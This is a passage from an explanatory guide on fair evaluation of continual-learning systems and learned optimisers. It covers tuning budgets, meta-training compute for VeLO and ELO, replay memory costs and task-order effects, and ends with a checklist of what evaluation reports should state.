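Limiting the length of each trial doesn't limit the number of trials. The settings Mesbahi and colleagues list for the catching game make 960 combinations. Trying each combination ten times would take 960 million steps, or 96 lifetimes of experience. In a simulator this only takes computing time, but the operator of a water-treatment plant could not run that many trials. A report should therefore give the number of combinations as well as the length of each trial.

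*Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* reports more than 8,000 experiments on image classifiers that learn new classes in stages, with separate datasets for tuning and testing. For each method, 30 random combinations of settings were tried on the first dataset, each with five task orders. The best combination was then tested, unchanged, on the second.

One comparison used two datasets, each with 100 random ImageNet classes and no class in common. On the classes used for tuning, newer methods generally did better than older ones, as their papers had reported. On the other 100 classes, two of the newest methods, FOSTER and MEMO, did clearly worse than several older ones. Both sets came from ImageNet, so even a modest change of data was enough to change the ranking. One slightly older method, DER, did well on both.

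### The cost of meta-training

M's 20 steps per alphabet don't include its meta-training. Suppose that took 40,000 steps. M saves 80 steps per alphabet compared with F after a reset, so it would take 500 alphabets to save as many steps as the meta-training used.

M's lead over L peaks at 180 steps, after the fifth alphabet. If meta-training took more than 180 steps, M's total is higher than L's throughout the sequence. M may still be the better choice if practice steps are much easier to run than test steps, as when a robot can practise in simulation but has to be tested on real equipment. A report should give both totals and include the pretraining of F and L.

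Developers of learned optimisers usually justify the computing used in meta-training by saying that users will save as much over many later jobs. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* points out that only new jobs count towards this saving, since meta-training has already produced good solutions to the practice tasks. VeLO's meta-training took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the computing used to train GPT-3, according to Moudgil and colleagues. If VeLO halved the computing needed for each new job, users would have to apply it to jobs that would otherwise take 8,000 TPU-months in total to save as much computing as meta-training used.

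The paper's own tests make savings of that size doubtful. They compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers, all at default settings, on four large training jobs. After a fixed number of steps on ImageNet, VeLO's training loss was 0.105 and Adam's was 0.047. VeLO had the lowest training loss on a graph-learning job, at 0.0153 against Adam's 0.0165, but it was not consistently the best.

VeLO's results also depended on the run length that the user entered. It reached the target training loss in time only when the user entered 75% of the allowed run on an advertising dataset, and only when the user entered 100% on the graph-learning job. A user who has to try both values needs two training runs, which uses up much of the promised saving.

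Huang and colleagues give a good example of how to report compute use. They list each method's meta-training time on one H100 GPU, always for 100,000 outer-loop updates.

| Learned optimiser | Standard meta-training | With ELO |
|---|---|---|
| small_fc | 3 h 14 min | 4 h 23 min |
| Celo2 | 5 h 11 min | 6 h 25 min |

ELO raised small_fc's accuracy with the ImageNet transformer from 32% to 75%, but this table shows that it also used 36% more meta-training time. An extra 69 minutes of standard meta-training seems unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The extra time is a more plausible explanation for Celo2's gains of half a point or less. A run with equal meta-training time would settle the question.

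### Unequal memory and computing

Comparing systems by step count accounts for the new data they use but not for the old data they replay. If L replays ten old batches with every new one, its 25 steps on the fifth alphabet involve 275 batches, almost 14 times as many as M's 20 steps.

Differences in computing can decide which method wins. *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning* (2023) gave each method the same limited computing budget per time step, and simple replay outperformed all the more specialised methods in the study. This held under several budgets and for longer sequences, so a specialised method that wins without a limit may owe its lead partly to extra computing.

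*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines the objective as earning the highest average reward with a fixed amount of computation per time step. This suits agents that have to act in real time, but a fair comparison with replay must also limit storage.

Memory use can also grow during a test. DER, which did so well on unfamiliar classes, adds parameters for every new task, so its size grows in proportion to the number of tasks. Its accuracy after ten tasks doesn't show whether it would be practical to run for a thousand.

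Listing exactly what each system carries from one stage to the next also helps, as *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* does for all eight of its methods. In-place TTT, for example, carries nothing over, so like M it can score well but can't benefit from earlier stages.

### Relying on one task order

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* ran its domain test in a single order, with biology last, so the test could not show whether any method would forget biology. GEPA lost its finance gains during the biology stage, but without results from another order, we can't tell whether finance is easy to forget or biology is especially disruptive.

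Five alphabets have 120 possible orders, which is usually too many to test. Five rotations (1-2-3-4-5, 2-3-4-5-1, and so on) put every alphabet in every position once. Averaging the results at each position then shows whether L gets faster, without mixing in differences between the alphabets. However, rotation mostly keeps the same neighbours together, so the evaluator should add a few random orders to test whether L depends on each alphabet resembling the one before.

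Asawa and colleagues averaged repeated runs, which could use different task orders, but an average can hide a serious failure. In *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, a method called BEEF broke down numerically on some runs and gave no usable result. A report should count such runs as failures instead of leaving them out.

Some sequences have a natural order. Putting February's Wikipedia edits before January's, for example, would change what the test measures. In those cases, repeating the test on other periods or other sets of facts serves the same purpose as shuffling.

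### What a report should state

- What the system includes, what it carries from one task to the next, and what a reset erases.
- What training it had before the test, including meta-training, how much computing that took, and whether it could have included the test tasks.
- Which settings the designers tuned, on what data, with how many combinations and for how long.
- How the tasks are related, which orders the evaluator used, and whether the system knew when the task changed.
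- The results for each task with resets, with carried state, on return visits and after unrelated tasks.
- How much new data, memory and computing each system used.
- The pass mark, the step limit, the number of repeated runs, how much they varied, and how many failed.
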